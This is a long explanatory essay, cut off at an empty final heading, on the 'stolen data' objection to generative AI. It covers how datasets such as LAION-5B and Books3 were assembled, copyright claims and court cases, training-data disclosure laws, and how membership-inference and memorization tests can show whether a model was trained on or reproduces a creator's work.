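# The "stolen data" objection to generative AI: judging it, and deciding whether a creative community should use such tools

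## How generative models are built from existing work, and what "stolen" can mean

Generative AI produces text, images, music or video, usually from a short request in ordinary language. Developers build it from existing work such as novels, photographs, news reports, songs and forum posts. They copied much of that work without asking, and many artists, writers and musicians call this theft. Some refuse to use the tools, and some communities ban them. Developers and their defenders reply that training is lawful, that it turns works into something new, and that it differs little from how a student learns by reading and looking.

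The phrase "stolen data" covers several complaints that rest on different facts. To judge whether any of them holds for a particular tool, a person needs to know roughly how such tools are built and what copyright protects.

### Gathering the collection

A developer computes a generative model from training data, which can be texts, images or recordings. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) lists the usual sources: material that automatic programs copy from websites in bulk (scraping), collections that other people have put together, pirate sites, customers' own data, and works licensed from publishers or specialist suppliers.

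LAION-5B, an image collection that a German non-profit released in 2022, shows how scraping works at scale. To build it, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) started with Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied web pages since 2008. They looked for images with alt text, the hidden caption that screen readers read aloud to blind visitors, and used some 300 small machines to download the pictures. CLIP, an OpenAI model that rates how well a caption fits a picture, then scored each pair. The team discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all others below 0.26, which removed about 90 percent of 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion. A drawing labelled "IMG_2041" would probably have scored too low to be kept, so artists who wrote careful captions for blind visitors made their work more likely to be included.

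The published collection is a very long table of web addresses, captions, image sizes and scores, with no pictures. LAION's *Questions, answered* explains that the organisation discarded the photos after scoring them, and that anyone who wants the images must fetch them from the original sites. Schuhmann and colleagues say this takes a week with ten machines. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, trained it on subsets of the list. So the images were copied at least twice, once by LAION and again by whoever trained a model, and a complaint to one does not reach the other. TechnoLlama's *Photographer sues LAION for copyright infringement* describes the case of Robert Kneschke, a photographer who found "heaps of images from my portfolio" through the collection, some with watermarks. He asked LAION to remove them and then sued. LAION's standing answer to such requests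 is that it stores no images and has nothing to remove.

Schuhmann and colleagues state that they notified nobody, including the makers of those images. They infer consent from robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner can tell crawlers to keep out, reasoning that owners who don't block crawlers have consented to crawling. This is weak evidence of artists' consent, because whoever runs the site controls the file, and an artist who posts on a gallery platform cannot edit it. Permission to crawl a page is also different from permission to train an image generator on what the page shows. LAION (2024) reports that it withdrew the list in December 2023 because of links to suspected child abuse images, not because of copyright, and reissued it the following August with 5.5 billion pairs.

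Shawn Presser, then out of work, made the Books3 dataset in a week, according to *The Battle Over Books3 Could Change AI Forever*. He found links to the contents of Bibliotik, a shadow library (a site that offers unauthorised copies of books), and converted about 196,000 books to plain text, including works by Stephen King and Margaret Atwood. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) then added Books3 to a larger text collection of 22 parts, where it came to about 101 gibibytes and made up 12 percent of the training mix. They wanted it because long texts help a model keep a story coherent. The average Books3 file was 538 kibibytes, compared with about 4 for a web page in the same collection.

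Gao and colleagues' table records no consent from the writers whose books are in Books3, and they add that the site hosting the files had no authority to post them. The same table marks Books3 as "public" because they used that word for anything freely and readily available online. The Copyright Office warns that "publicly available" does not mean authorised, and the same caution applies when any company describes its data that way. The *Dataset Card for the_pile_books3* on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data, now lists the collection as defunct because of reported infringement. By then Meta and other companies had trained models on it, as the journalist Alex Reisner recounts in Literary Hub's *Alex Reisner on Covering Books3 and Fighting Piracy*.

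A developer can also buy books. Three authors sued Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court's ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), describes how the company used nearly every route. Anthropic downloaded Books3 in early 2021, then at least five million copies of books from the shadow library LibGen and two million from another. In 2024 it asked major publishers about licences, in "an email or two", and let the talks lapse. It then spent many millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

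Before training, developers filter junk and duplicates from the data and clean what remains. Cleaning can remove the name of the author or copyright owner along with the page numbers, which is one reason credit is hard to restore afterwards.

### From collection to weights to output

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them, which start out random. To train a language model, software first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own number). As the software goes through a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software compares this prediction with the token the author wrote and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The Copyright Office's example is a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* that opens "There are few people". Training on it makes "people" slightly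 more probable after "There are few". Training on a Lemony Snicket novel, where the same three words are followed by "sights", makes "sights" more probable. Trillions of these adjustments, across all the works in the collection, produce the finished weights.

Many image generators are trained differently. The training software adds random noise to captioned pictures and adjusts the model's weights until the model can predict the noise and so remove it.

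Given a prompt, a language model picks a probable next token, adds it to the text and repeats. An image model of this kind starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, with the prompt in place of the caption used in training. Neither model accesses the training collection while generating. The weights are a separate file, which a company can distribute without any of the books or pictures. (A product may also search the web and add what it finds to the prompt. This is new copying and raises separate questions.) Once weights are released, anyone who has them can train them further, for example on a single artist's drawings.

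It is disputed whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. Google told the Copyright Office that they do not, while news publishers pointed to outputs that matched their articles almost word for word. The Office cites the legal scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who offer a way to resolve the dispute. They argue that the patterns in a model range from very abstract to very specific, and that a specific enough pattern is the work itself. This is called memorization, and how much of it occurs in a given tool is something to test.

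### What copyright protects

Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, lines or notes that somebody set down. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes ideas, facts and methods, and courts generally treat style as unprotected too. An illustrator can't own the technique of loose ink outlines with pastel washes, but copyright protects each drawing made that way and may also protect a character apart from any one picture of it. Asking for "a fox in the style of" some illustrator is therefore usually lawful, while asking for a studio's cartoon dog may not be, even if the result matches no single image in the training data.

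Copyright therefore gives little help to an artist who objects to imitation of her style. But a developer cannot answer the whole objection by showing that its outputs are new, because training requires copying entire works before any output exists. In *Bartz* the judge listed four kinds of copy: a working copy for the training set, a cleaned copy, a tokenized copy, and the compressed copy that, according to the authors who sued, the weights retained. Such copying needs either permission or a legal exception. In the United States the main exception is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts decide whether it applies by weighing four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. LAION relies on a European exception for research. American judges have so far reached different results on different facts. The *Bartz* court found training on books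 to be fair use, while TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports a ruling against Ross, which had built an AI tool for legal research.

### Four claims under one word

"Stolen" can refer to four different claims. The acquisition claim is that the developer obtained its copies unlawfully, for instance from a shadow library. The consent claim is that the developer used works without the makers' permission, credit or payment, however it obtained the copies. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Schultz reports the broadest version of this claim, found in lawsuits and protest letters, that every single image needs permission. The reproduction claim is that the model holds copies of works and can reproduce them. The value claim is that the model's output competes with the creators whose work it was trained on and takes income from them.

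Courts have already had to separate these claims. In *Bartz*, the judge ruled that training was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but that the company had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users any infringing copy. *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) reports that the remaining claim, over acquisition, was settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,100 a title. Some of the authors thought this small beside the continuing threat from generative models, a grievance that falls under the value claim, which the settlement did not cover.

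The value claim failed in the suit that PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) summarises. Meta trained on thirteen authors' books without their consent and still won, on a record with no evidence of market harm. The finding is limited to what those authors proved and leaves open what others might prove.

Creators' own organisations also divide along these lines. The Writers' Guild of Great Britain's *Writers and AI* calls AI a significant threat to writers' work and earnings, and asks for a law requiring firms to disclose their training data. In the American litigation against OpenAI, the rightsholders' group Copyright Alliance (2026) argues separately about the use of pirated sources and the harm to markets. Authors Alliance, also a writers' group, takes the other side on market harm. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, explains its objection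 to "market dilution", the theory that a flood of competing works counts as harm even when none of them copies anything.

In an invented case, Ruta Holm illustrates children's books and keeps 400 drawings on her own website, each with a good caption. A crawler copies the pages, most of the drawings are added to a list like LAION-5B, and a company downloads them to train an image generator. Nobody asks her, names her or pays her, so the consent claim is true. The acquisition claim is doubtful, since her site was open to everyone and the answer may depend on the country. To judge the reproduction and value claims, somebody would have to test the generator and look at her commissions.

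Any of the claims can be true without the others. Suppose Holm sold the company a licence to train on files that she would send, but an engineer took the drawings from a pirate site instead. If the finished tool writes descriptions of museum prints and makes no pictures, only the acquisition claim is true. If the same tool were trained without her permission on drawings from her open website, in a country whose law allows the copying, only the consent claim would be true. Only the reproduction claim would be true if she licensed and delivered the drawings, but one drawing of a heron appeared in the collection several hundred times and an image generator reproduced it almost line for line for the staff of a museum that would never have hired her.

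A licence does least to remove the value claim. Holm might take a flat fee, never have her work reproduced by the model, and still lose two regular publishers to the generator three years later. She might also lose them to a model that never used her drawings. In that case her loss would be real, but her complaint would be about automation, and no account of where the training data came from could answer it.

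### Whose wrong, and whose decision

If one of these claims holds against a developer, whether the user shares in the wrong depends on the claim. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* sued Anthropic, not its customers. An unlawful download happens before anyone uses the model, although a subscription may reward the developer for it. Reproduction involves users more directly, because anyone who publishes a generated copy of Holm's heron is distributing that copy themselves. Lost income also comes about largely through users, since Holm loses the commission when a publisher chooses the generator over her.

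People deciding whether to use or accept generative AI have different concerns. An illustrator choosing software for rough sketches has to satisfy her conscience and perhaps her clients. A client who commissions a cover wants to know whether the finished picture could infringe copyright. A magazine editor has to rely on what contributors disclose. Convention organizers have to judge several hundred tables of strangers' work in a weekend, and platform moderators need rules they can apply to uploads they know nothing about.

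For all of these claims, it makes sense to start with what the developer trained the tool on and whether the tool reproduces those works. The acquisition and consent claims depend on the data's provenance (the record of where it came from and on what terms). The reproduction claim depends on tests, some of which a user can run without the developer's help. The next questions, in order, are whether copying without permission is wrong and, if so, who is responsible; what the local law says; how incomes have been affected; and whether the developer has obtained permission or could. A community should also ask its members what they object to before it drafts a rule. A rule that admits only tools with fully licensed training data would satisfy a member who cares about consent but would not help one who is losing commissions.

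## Finding out what a tool was trained on

The best place to start is the developer's published summary of its training data. The next best sources, roughly from most to least reliable, are court records, search tools for known collections, researchers' audits and statistical tests on the model. A developer has no obvious reason to falsely admit to scraping the web, whereas a statistical test gives only a probability. A source's absence from the summary is much weaker evidence, because the developer may have used sources it doesn't mention.

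The search also requires the name and version of the model, which may differ from the name of the app. Adobe's Firefly app lets customers choose models from other companies, and Creative Bloq's *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'* points out that those companies "haven't made the same training commitments as Adobe". What Adobe publishes about its own model therefore doesn't apply to pictures made with another company's model.

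### What the law makes developers publish

In the European Union, the AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the market to publish a summary of its training content. This has applied to new models, including open-source ones, since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. Developers must use a template from the European Commission. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they have to name the large public datasets they used and the crawlers they ran, give the dates of the crawling, and list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped. Small companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Developers also have to disclose whether they trained on their customers' data or on synthetic (AI-generated) data. For private datasets that are not publicly known, they can give a general description.

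Developers don't have to list individual works. *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* (Scannell, Moore and Keaveny, 2025) calls the result "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail". The Commission ranks domains by how much content the developer took from each, so a big gallery platform will probably appear. A small company lists at most 1,000 domains, and Ruta Holm's site, with its 400 drawings, has almost no chance of being among them. She could read a complete and honest filing and still not know whether the developer had her work.

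The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office made its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August and has opened a complaint tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered copyright as well as safety.

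California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI offered to the public in the state, with exemptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. Mondaq, a legal news service, counts 12 required items, including the sources and owners of the data, the number of data points, the period of collection, and whether the datasets include copyrighted works. Goodwin (2026), a law firm, warns that the law may also apply to companies that materially modify someone else's model.

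Enforcement is much vaguer in California than in Europe. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that legislators did not define "high-level" and provided no compliance mechanism. According to a committee analysis cited by Perkins Coie, the state would probably rely on its general law against unfair competition. Davis+Gilbert report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all filed by the deadline, while Elon Musk's company xAI sued to have the law struck down. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the early filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions without details of particular datasets.

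In Europe, the large companies were slow to publish summaries of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft, and scored all five on up to 242 points. Microsoft answered the question of whether it trained on public data by stating that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

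The same researchers now run a tracker, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. By December 2026 they had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that should have one but apparently don't, including the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. They give each summary letter grades for transparency and usefulness. They grade only the documentation, so a developer that took all its training data without asking could still earn an A by documenting this in detail.

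### Two filings compared

Illustrators and designers use the image generators Midjourney and FLUX. Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers version 8 of its models. Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX, covers its latest model in its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). The two companies answered the Commission's main questions as follows.

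| Question | Midjourney | Black Forest Labs (FLUX 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion |
| Large public datasets | None named | "N/a"; one other public dataset, Egocentric-100K, named as an example |
| Own crawling | Yes, from 2023 | No |
| Names of crawlers | None given | Not applicable |
| Main domains | ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites" | Not applicable |
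| Licences from rightsholders | Yes, unnamed | Yes, unnamed |
| Other private datasets | Yes, unnamed | Yes, unnamed |
| Customers' data | Yes | Yes, subject to opt-out |
| Synthetic data | Yes, possibly from internal models | Yes, from FLUX.1, FLUX.2 and internal models |

Midjourney's answer on domains is useless because the three domain endings it listed cover a large part of the web. When asked to name its crawlers, the company wrote "Deals are bound by confidentiality obligations", which seems to answer a different question.

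Midjourney was more forthcoming in California. Its *AB2013 Documentation* (2026) lists licensed and public-domain material, and also data that "may be protected by copyright and is used under fair use". This is in effect an admission that Midjourney did not license some of the works. The document also dates the company's data collection to 2022, a year before the crawling start date in its European filing. Both dates could be right, for instance if Midjourney began with collections made by others. Anyone checking a tool should read both filings where they exist, because California asks directly about copyright and Europe asks for the names of datasets and domains.

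The tracker gives FLUX 3 a B for transparency and Midjourney a D, but outsiders do not know much more about FLUX 3's main data sources than about Midjourney's. Black Forest Labs answered "no" to the question about crawling, so it did not have to list domains. The scoring method of Blankvoort and colleagues leaves out questions that do not apply, so the missing list did not lower its grade. The company bought or licensed data under confidential agreements and does not disclose whether its suppliers scraped the web. When the Commission asked how it had respected owners who reserved their rights, it replied that the third parties "implement a variety of measures to comply with applicable laws".

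A developer that buys a ready-made scraped collection can therefore disclose less than one that does its own scraping. The template is at least as much to blame for this as the company's answers. Still, the template did bring out some facts. A few weeks earlier, Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) had given the size of the company's datasets only as "billions of tokens".

Other developers give answers that are easier to follow up. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) names Flickr and a dataset called OpenImages v7, but not the company's private sources. OpenAI names Common Crawl as a source for GPT-6 Astra, and anyone can look up a website in Common Crawl's public index. A match shows that OpenAI could have had the page, though it may have filtered it out. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.5 Data Card* names Bingbot as the crawler for an image model. Site owners can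 look for Bingbot in their server logs, but it also collects pages for the Bing search engine, so a visit is only weak evidence that Microsoft used the site to train the model.

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that transparency mandates do not uncover the practices, standards and rationales behind a dataset. Even in a full list of sources, a developer that kept an artist's portfolio site by accident would report the same domain as one that sought it out for its style, though the reason can matter to the artist as much as the source.

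### Mistakes in reading a filing

"Publicly available" can safely be read to mean only that the developer was able to download the data, not that it had permission to use it. Books3, for example, was publicly available, but developers did not have permission to use it. According to the Commission's notes to the template, which Black Forest Labs left in its filing, some licences allow free downloads but prohibit training.

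Readers also overlook the base model. Many tools are fine-tuned, meaning that someone trained an existing model further on a smaller collection. The developer need only report the data it added and refer to the original model's summary, but that summary may not exist. Blankvoort and colleagues gave the makers of Bielik, a Polish language model, a B+ for transparency, yet Bielik is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, and Mistral had published no summary at the time. A small studio might advertise an image generator "trained on 800 public-domain engravings". If the studio started from Stable Diffusion, the engravings account for a tiny part of what the model learned, and the rest came from subsets of LAION-5B.

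Synthetic data can hide a source in the same way. Black Forest Labs lists no model that FLUX 3 depends on, but it trained FLUX 3 partly on pictures from FLUX.1 and FLUX.2. Whatever those models learned from human artists could reach FLUX 3 through those pictures. Tracing it would require the older models' summaries. The AI Accountability Lab lists several versions of FLUX.2 as having no summary, and FLUX.1 came out in 2024, so its summary isn't due until August 2027. When asked which models made the synthetic data for its image generator, Meta (2026) referred readers to a general web page.

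### Court records and search tools

Litigation can reveal facts that a company would not volunteer, because judges can order it to hand over internal records. Some cases also produce lists that anyone can search. The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for example, came with a list of roughly 480,000 books. A book's appearance on the list is strong evidence that the company downloaded it, but does not establish that the company trained a particular model on it. The company may also have downloaded or trained on books that are not listed, since the settlement covered only books that met conditions such as timely registration with the U.S. Copyright Office.

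A creator can use public search tools to check whether a known collection includes her work. Spawning, a company that artists helped to found, launched *Have I Been Trained* in 2022 to search one such collection, LAION-5B. An artist types in a name or uploads a picture and gets back the closest matches. These will include lookalikes, so she has to check that a match is her own picture. If it is, LAION listed it, but she still has to find out whether the tool's developer used LAION's list, and which part. The developers of early versions of Stable Diffusion have disclosed this, but Midjourney names no dataset.

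In March 2025, *The Atlantic* published a search page for LibGen, a pirate library, covering about 7.5 million books and 81 million research papers. Alex Reisner, who built the page, cautioned that nobody outside the AI companies can tell exactly which of those files they used. He copied the catalogue in January 2025, after some of the companies had downloaded their files, so it includes titles added later. A novelist who finds her book there has good evidence that pirates copied it and a reason to look further into any developer known to have used LibGen.

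### Audits of datasets

Even when a developer names a dataset, the dataset's own records may be wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative is a volunteer group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers that audits these records. For its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre and colleagues traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators and compared the original licences with those shown on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence more than 70 percent of the time and had an error rate above 50 percent. A developer could therefore comply with the licence on the download page and still break the terms set by the dataset's creator.

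The group's later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), extended the work to nearly 4,000 datasets and examined the terms on the material inside each dataset as well as the dataset's own licence. Fewer than 33 percent of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80 percent of the source content in the widely used ones had terms restricting commercial use. This can happen when someone compiles clips from a video site whose terms forbid commercial use and publishes the collection under a permissive licence. When a developer describes a dataset as "openly licensed", it is therefore worth asking who granted the licence and whether they owned the contents.

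These audits cover datasets, but they can't show which ones a secretive developer used. Researchers at Stanford CRFM tried to grade the developers directly, and their *Midjourney Transparency Report* gives the company a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data.

### Statistical tests on the model

Membership inference tests whether a particular item was in a model's training set. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the training items well, and the tester looks for traces of this. With a language model, the tester feeds in a passage, measures how well the model predicts each token, and guesses that the passage was in the training set if the score passes a threshold. With an image generator, the tester adds noise to a picture and measures how accurately the model predicts that noise.

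But a model also does well on ordinary material that it wasn't trained on. Duan and colleagues, in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), ran several of these tests on the Pythia language models, which were trained on a public collection called the Pile, so the correct answers were known. In most settings the tests barely beat guessing. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because the model sees each passage only about once among an enormous number of others, and because passages from outside the collection often overlap with passages inside it.

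Hayes and colleagues (2025) tried a method that requires far more computation because it involves training many comparison models. It worked better, but still scored below 0.7 in realistic conditions. The score is the probability that the test ranks a random training item above a random item from outside the training data, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

Suppose an illustrators' association submits 1,000 drawings to a test that flags 30 percent of the drawings that were in the training set and wrongly flags 10 percent of those that were not. Such a test would score roughly 0.7, about the best that Hayes and colleagues found. If 100 of the drawings were in the training set, the test flags 30 of them and 90 of the other 900, so only 25 percent of the 120 flagged drawings were in the set. If 500 were in the set, the test flags 150 correctly and 50 wrongly, so 75 percent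 of the flags are right.

In general, if *p* is the share of tested works that were in the training set, the chance that a flagged work was among them is

*p* × TPR ÷ (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The result depends heavily on *p*, and *p* is just what the filings leave out.

Zhang and colleagues make a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). The example assumed a false positive rate of 10 percent, but in a real dispute nobody can establish that figure. To measure it, a tester would need to know how the model would have scored Holm's heron if the developer had left the heron out, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial model. Testers usually use works they believe the developer never had instead, often because the works are newer. But newer works also differ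 in other ways. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) that on common test collections they could outperform the published methods without using the model, for instance by checking the dates mentioned in a text.

Zhang and colleagues accept some kinds of proof. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, coincidence is implausible. A writer can also prepare a test in advance by generating 100 random strings of characters, hiding one chosen at random on her website, and keeping the other 99 private. The random choice makes the false positive rate known, because if a later model never trained on her site, the published string has only a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest of the 100. The method doesn't help with work that is already online, and it fails if the developer's filters remove the string.

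Someone with a large body of work can also pool evidence from many pieces. *CDI* (Dubiński et al., 2025) reports that as few as 70 images can be enough to identify, with more than 99 percent confidence, whether a developer trained an image generator on a collection. Holm has plenty of drawings, but she would also need similar unpublished ones for comparison and access to the model's numerical predictions, which a company that offers its generator only through a website does not provide. If her unpublished drawings were rougher or more recent than the published ones, the problem that Das and colleagues found would return.

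### Grading Midjourney version 8

Three grades are enough for practical decisions. A tool is documented if an outsider can identify its main sources, including those behind any base model or synthetic data, and can check whether a given site or collection is among them. It is partly documented if an outsider can do this for at least one substantial source, and unknown if the developer describes only the kinds of data used. The text model Apertus 1.5 is documented because the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) built it from public datasets and aimed to make the training data fully transparent and reproducible. GPT-6 Astra is partly documented because outsiders can identify Common Crawl as a substantial source and check what it contains.

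For version 8, Midjourney lists only its own models as dependencies, so there is no outside base model to trace. It discloses that it uses crawling, purchased data, customers' data and synthetic data, but names no dataset, crawler, supplier or individual site. Founder David Holz told *Forbes* in 2022 that the company had trained on published open datasets and a broad scrape of the internet, without seeking artists' consent. Finding a work in LAION-5B with the public search tools therefore suggests that it was used to train the early versions, but is little evidence about version 8. Stanford's score of zero for data acquisition is slightly out of date, because Midjourney has since disclosed its general methods. Outsiders can't run statistical tests because the company keeps its weights private.

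Midjourney's grade is "unknown". It would rise to "partly documented" if Midjourney replaced ".com, .org, and .net" with the list of domains the Commission asks for. An editor whose only rule is against tools trained on unlicensed work can still decide, because Midjourney told California it relies on fair use for some of its data. An editor concerned about pirated sources has no evidence either way. Holm cannot find out whether her drawings were among the billion.

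## Testing whether a tool gives back the works it was trained on

Holm cannot find out whether Midjourney trained on her drawings, but she can test the reproduction claim by looking at the pictures it generates. If a model reproduces a long passage or a detailed picture that nobody put in the prompt, its weights must hold enough information to rebuild it.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization from extraction, which people often confuse. Memorization concerns what is stored in a model's weights, and extraction happens when someone gets the model to reproduce a training item in its output. A model can memorize a work that nobody manages to extract, so a failed attempt doesn't show that the work wasn't memorized. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, use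 "regurgitation" for copies that appear when nobody is trying to get them. They note that researchers have seldom measured how often this happens, although it is what most users need to know.

### Why models retain some works and lose most

Training pushes a model towards copying. According to *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025), a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, would reproduce only its training pictures if it were powerful enough and perfectly trained. Real models are too small to store all their training images. The version of Stable Diffusion that researchers tested in 2023 had 890 million weights and 160 million training images, or fewer than six weights per image, while a single picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 colour values.

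Repetition strongly affects what such a model retains, because each pass over an item adjusts the weights towards it again. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports that Phi 4, whose training data included no whole copyrighted books, could still complete passages from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, both of which appear all over the web.

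Larger models generally memorize more of their training data. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 on Books3, and the larger one memorized far more of the same books. A model can also memorize an unusual item that appears only once. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) picked out the 500 pictures that looked least like the others and tried to recover them from Imagen, a Google image generator. They recovered three, each of which appeared only once in the training data. The same method recovered none of 10,000 unusual pictures from Stable Diffusion, a smaller model with more training data.

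*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reports that some music generators memorize more as their training sets shrink. That is a reason for extra care with a model fine-tuned on one artist's portfolio. If Holm's 400 drawings each appear once among a billion images, a general-purpose generator will probably memorize almost none of them. It is much more likely to memorize the heron that appears several hundred times.

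### Images: the 2023 study and a later audit

The best-known image study is now dated, since it tested a version of Stable Diffusion from 2022. Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates, used their captions as prompts, and generated 500 pictures for each, or 175 million in total. Two pictures from the same prompt normally differ because each starts from different random noise. The team therefore looked for prompts where at least ten of the 500 pictures were almost the same, and compared those pictures with the training images. By a strict measure of pixel difference, the model had reproduced 94 training images. When the team also checked by eye, the total rose to 109.

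That is about one in 3,200 of the images most likely to be memorized. Most of the 109 had at least 100 near-copies in the training data, though the search was designed to favour such images. Photographs of people made up 58 percent, products for sale 17 percent, and logos and posters 14 percent, so few were other kinds of art. Imagen reproduced a larger share, 23 of the 1,000 most repeated images.

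The measure also counted only images that matched a particular training image. It excluded a recognizable portrait of Obama because the portrait matched no particular photograph. It would also exclude a new picture of a studio's cartoon dog, although copyright may protect the character.

It can be hard to tell which picture a model has copied. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) reports an audit of Stable Diffusion 2 that used prompts known to reproduce training images. The audit traced the prompts to 164 images, mostly a flooring company's product photographs. When the images were tested individually, none passed a statistical test for copying, and the comparison pictures typically resembled the supposed sources more closely than the model's outputs did. When similar photographs were tested as groups, 27 of 56 groups passed. The model seems to have retained a standard layout more than any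 one photograph. But the audit matched prompts to images by caption, which can identify the wrong source.

Neither result gives a copying rate for Midjourney 8 or FLUX 3, which differ from these models in size and training data.

### Books in models that anyone can download

With text, researchers can calculate the chance of a copy without waiting for one to appear. Cooper and colleagues took 200 books from Books3 and 14 models with downloadable weights. They chose half the books at random and picked the other half to include popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who had sued Meta. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, which is about 37 words. This is the product of the probabilities of the separate tokens:

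*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90 percent would produce the whole 50-token run only about 0.5 percent of the time (0.9^50). The team counted a passage as memorized if *p* was at least 0.1 percent. As a check, they ran the same test on a novel published after Llama's training ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage reached a trillionth of that threshold.

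Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6 percent of passages sampled from Books3 on average, but far more of some books. The table gives the share of each book's text in passages the model would return with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
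| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Richard Kadrey, a plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*, wrote *Sandman Slim*. His consent claim holds, but he would have had little evidence for a reproduction claim. J. K. Rowling would have had plenty, because the team got Llama 3.1 70B to write out nearly all 304 pages of *Harry Potter*, starting from the first few words, with a 99.2 percent match to the book.

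How much of a book a model returns can depend on the test and on the model. The share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that Llama 3.1 70B would return rose from about 12.5 percent to nearly 80 percent when the prompt contained 800 tokens of the book instead of 50. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, but models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized about 4 and 6 percent.

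The 0.1 percent threshold is meant for research, and readers can easily mistake it for a measure of the risk to ordinary users. If a model returns a passage with probability 0.001 per attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999^*n*. That chance is about 1 percent for ten attempts and about 63 percent for 1,000, and it takes roughly 3,000 attempts to reach 95 percent.

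Each attempt also requires the 50 tokens that come just before the passage, and only someone with the book could tell which of the thousand answers matched it. A novelist drafting her own scene won't do this by accident. But if a million users of a popular tool typed the same famous opening, about 1,000 of them would get the copy. These figures apply only if the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If it searches for the most likely continuation instead, it may return such a passage on the first attempt, because every alternative is even less likely.

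### Books in commercial chatbots

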